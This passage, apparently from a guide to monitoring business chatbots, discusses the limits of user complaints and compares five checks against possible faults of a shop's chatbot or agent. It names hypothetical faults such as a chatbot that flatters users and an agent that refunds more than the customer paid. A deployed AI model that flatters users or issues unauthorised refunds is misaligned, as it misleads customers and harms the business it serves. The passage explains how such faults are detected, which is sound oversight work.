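If a customer reports that the chatbot promised 30 days, an employee can confirm the fault at once by comparing the conversation with the policy, without a baseline. Employees do need a baseline to interpret the number of complaints, because it can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a more visible complaint button in the app.

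Complaints also come from an unrepresentative sample of the people affected. People who don't notice an error can't report it, and some who notice shop elsewhere instead. Others never deal with the system directly, such as loan applicants who get a refusal letter and don't know that a model made the decision.

Users may even like a fault. The customer wrongly promised 30 days probably rates the answer higher than one correctly told 14, because the benefit is immediate, while the harm comes later or falls on somebody else. The same applies to flattery and excessive refunds.

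Employees can act as a first group of users. Murphy and Underwood report that Microsoft validates new models in the interface of Azure, its cloud service, partly by whether enough employees press the thumbs-up button. Microsoft also has other language models judge the output. Murphy and Underwood think this helps eliminate outrageous answers but doesn't provide a clear measure of quality, and few organisations have as many employees to ask.

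### Which check finds which fault

The table applies the five checks to faults that the shop's chatbot or agent might have.

| Fault | Two versions at once | Known-answer test | Rules | Random audit | User complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new version gives worse answers | Yes, if the measure reflects it soon | Yes, on the questions asked | Only if it breaks a rule | Yes, if the drop is large | If users notice |
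| The returns policy changes and the chatbot's answer does not | No, both versions are wrong | Only with an updated answer key | Only with an updated rule | Yes, if reviewers know the new policy | Late, after a refused return |
| The product index slowly goes out of date | No, if both versions use it | Only with questions about new products | Yes, with a limit on the index's age | Yes, once errors are common enough | Some of it |
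| One conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong | Hardly ever | Only if a question triggers it | Yes, if a rule covers it | Hardly ever | Possibly, if the harm is obvious |
| The agent refunds more than the customer paid | Only if it happens often in one version | Only in a test with practice orders | Yes, before the payment | Only if the case is in the sample | Unlikely, since the customer gains |
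| The agent refunds the wrong order | Only if it happens often in one version | Only in a test with practice orders | Often not | Only if the case is in the sample | Probably |
| The chatbot flatters users | No, if the measure is approval | Yes, with questions designed for it | Hard to write | Yes, if reviewers look for it | Unlikely |
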